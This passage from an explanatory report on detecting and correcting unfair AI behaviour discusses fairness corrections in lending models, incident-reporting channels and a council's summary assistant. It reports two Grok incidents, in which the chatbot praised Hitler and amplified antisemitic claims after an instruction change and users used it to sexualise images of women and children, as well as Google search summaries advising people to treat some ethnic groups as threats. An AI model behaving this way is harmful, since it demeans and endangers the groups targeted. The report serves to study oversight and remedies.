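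Three gaps widened where groups were nearly equal, but this is weaker evidence of harm than the count suggests. The gaps grew by 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points, and two of them compared types of business, not groups of people. A version of the tool designed to equalize error rates did more harm, widening one gap in agricultural lending from 7.3 to 17.7 points.

Closing a gap can also hurt everyone. In the consumer credit data, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The correction brought the ratio down to 0.97, but the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in each of the four groups, up from less than 4%. Only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. Part of the increase in predicted defaults came from a change in how the study chose cutoffs, and Narla did not separate that part from the effect of the fairness constraint.

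The council cannot adjust a cutoff, because a summary has no score. It can change the prompt instead, but if it refines the new prompt on 100 letters and then tests it on the same 100, the prompt will seem to work better than it does.

### Two changes to Grok

Public incidents give some idea of how long correction takes. On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic claims about people with Jewish surnames.

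xAI's explanation appears at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that feeds into Grok brought back a set of old instructions. They told Grok, among other things, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging. As a result, it repeated and reinforced extremist views from users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

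xAI said that it noticed the responses itself on the morning of 8 July. But X users and the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, also complained that day, according to KSL's *X removes posts by Musk chatbot Grok after antisemitism complaints*. A post from Grok's account said that xAI had acted "since being made aware of the content", so outside complaints probably played a part.

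To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the system and reran it to see whether the fault disappeared, a method called ablation. This narrowed the problem to three lines of instructions. A deployer can test its own prompt this way, but not hidden instructions that its supplier adds.

The full cause is less certain than xAI's statement suggests. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Because the two changes were only a few days apart, an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed.

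The second incident began in late December 2025, when Grok gained an "edit image" button. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) describes how users began altering photographs to undress women and children. Complaints spread on X. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted the company on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X announced restrictions on 14 January, about three weeks after the feature appeared. The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports that the restrictions were not yet working. A provider should therefore test a correction with the requests that caused the harm before announcing it.

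Ofcom is investigating, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service, as UK law requires. It published a further update on the case in October 2026.

Both incidents were extreme and public, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a provider would learn that its model leaves out one group's grounds of appeal.

### How outside reports reach a provider

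People outside a company often find problems by accident and post about them. In August 2026 a Reddit user noticed that Google's AI-written search summaries treated some groups as a threat. Tangermann and Christian (2026) describe their own searches in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. The answer to "I'm alone with an African" included advice to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe, and a search about an Indian person produced similar advice. These searches were an informal paired test that anyone could repeat.

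Dai and colleagues argue that social media mostly draws attention to problems that are funny or shocking and affect many people. A mundane fault that affects a small group may go unnoticed there. They propose reporting systems that pool individuals' experiences with one AI system over time and trigger action when a pattern emerges. The US system for reporting vaccine side effects works this way, comparing how often people report a problem with how often it would normally occur. Dai's team knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

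Pooling user reports is necessary because one bad summary could be an ordinary mistake, while 40 similar reports from one group would justify an investigation. Like other user signals, though, the reports couldn't measure the size of the gap.

Formal channels for reporting faults in AI work badly. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 of them and consulted 49 experts for *FLARE-AI*. Many AI researchers did not know that some of these channels existed. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports, and having to give a name could deter an employee or a benefit claimant. Some accepted only reports of security vulnerabilities, so a report about unequal treatment might not qualify.

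Most of the forms also asked only for the model's name or left other details to a free-text box. Developers told the researchers they need the model's version, the product the person used it through, and the person's location. Without the version, a provider may test a newer model, fail to reproduce the fault and close the report. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same fault.

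The FLARE-AI reporting form has six required questions and can send one report to several developers and incident databases. Several organisations have agreed to receive its reports. The team that built it improved it by watching security researchers use it, but has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster corrections.

The council can avoid many of these problems by sending its supplier a report that is easy to reproduce. The report should include the version records for the affected period and the invented letters from the council's daily test, with the results for each writing style. The supplier can run these letters immediately because they are invented. Sending this report is separate from any legal duty to report a serious incident.

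The council also needs to hear from residents, who currently never see the summary. It could enclose the summary with each decision and ask whether it gives the resident's reason for appealing. The question should be in plain language, with translations and a phone number, because the people whose letters the assistant handles worst may also find it hardest to write back.
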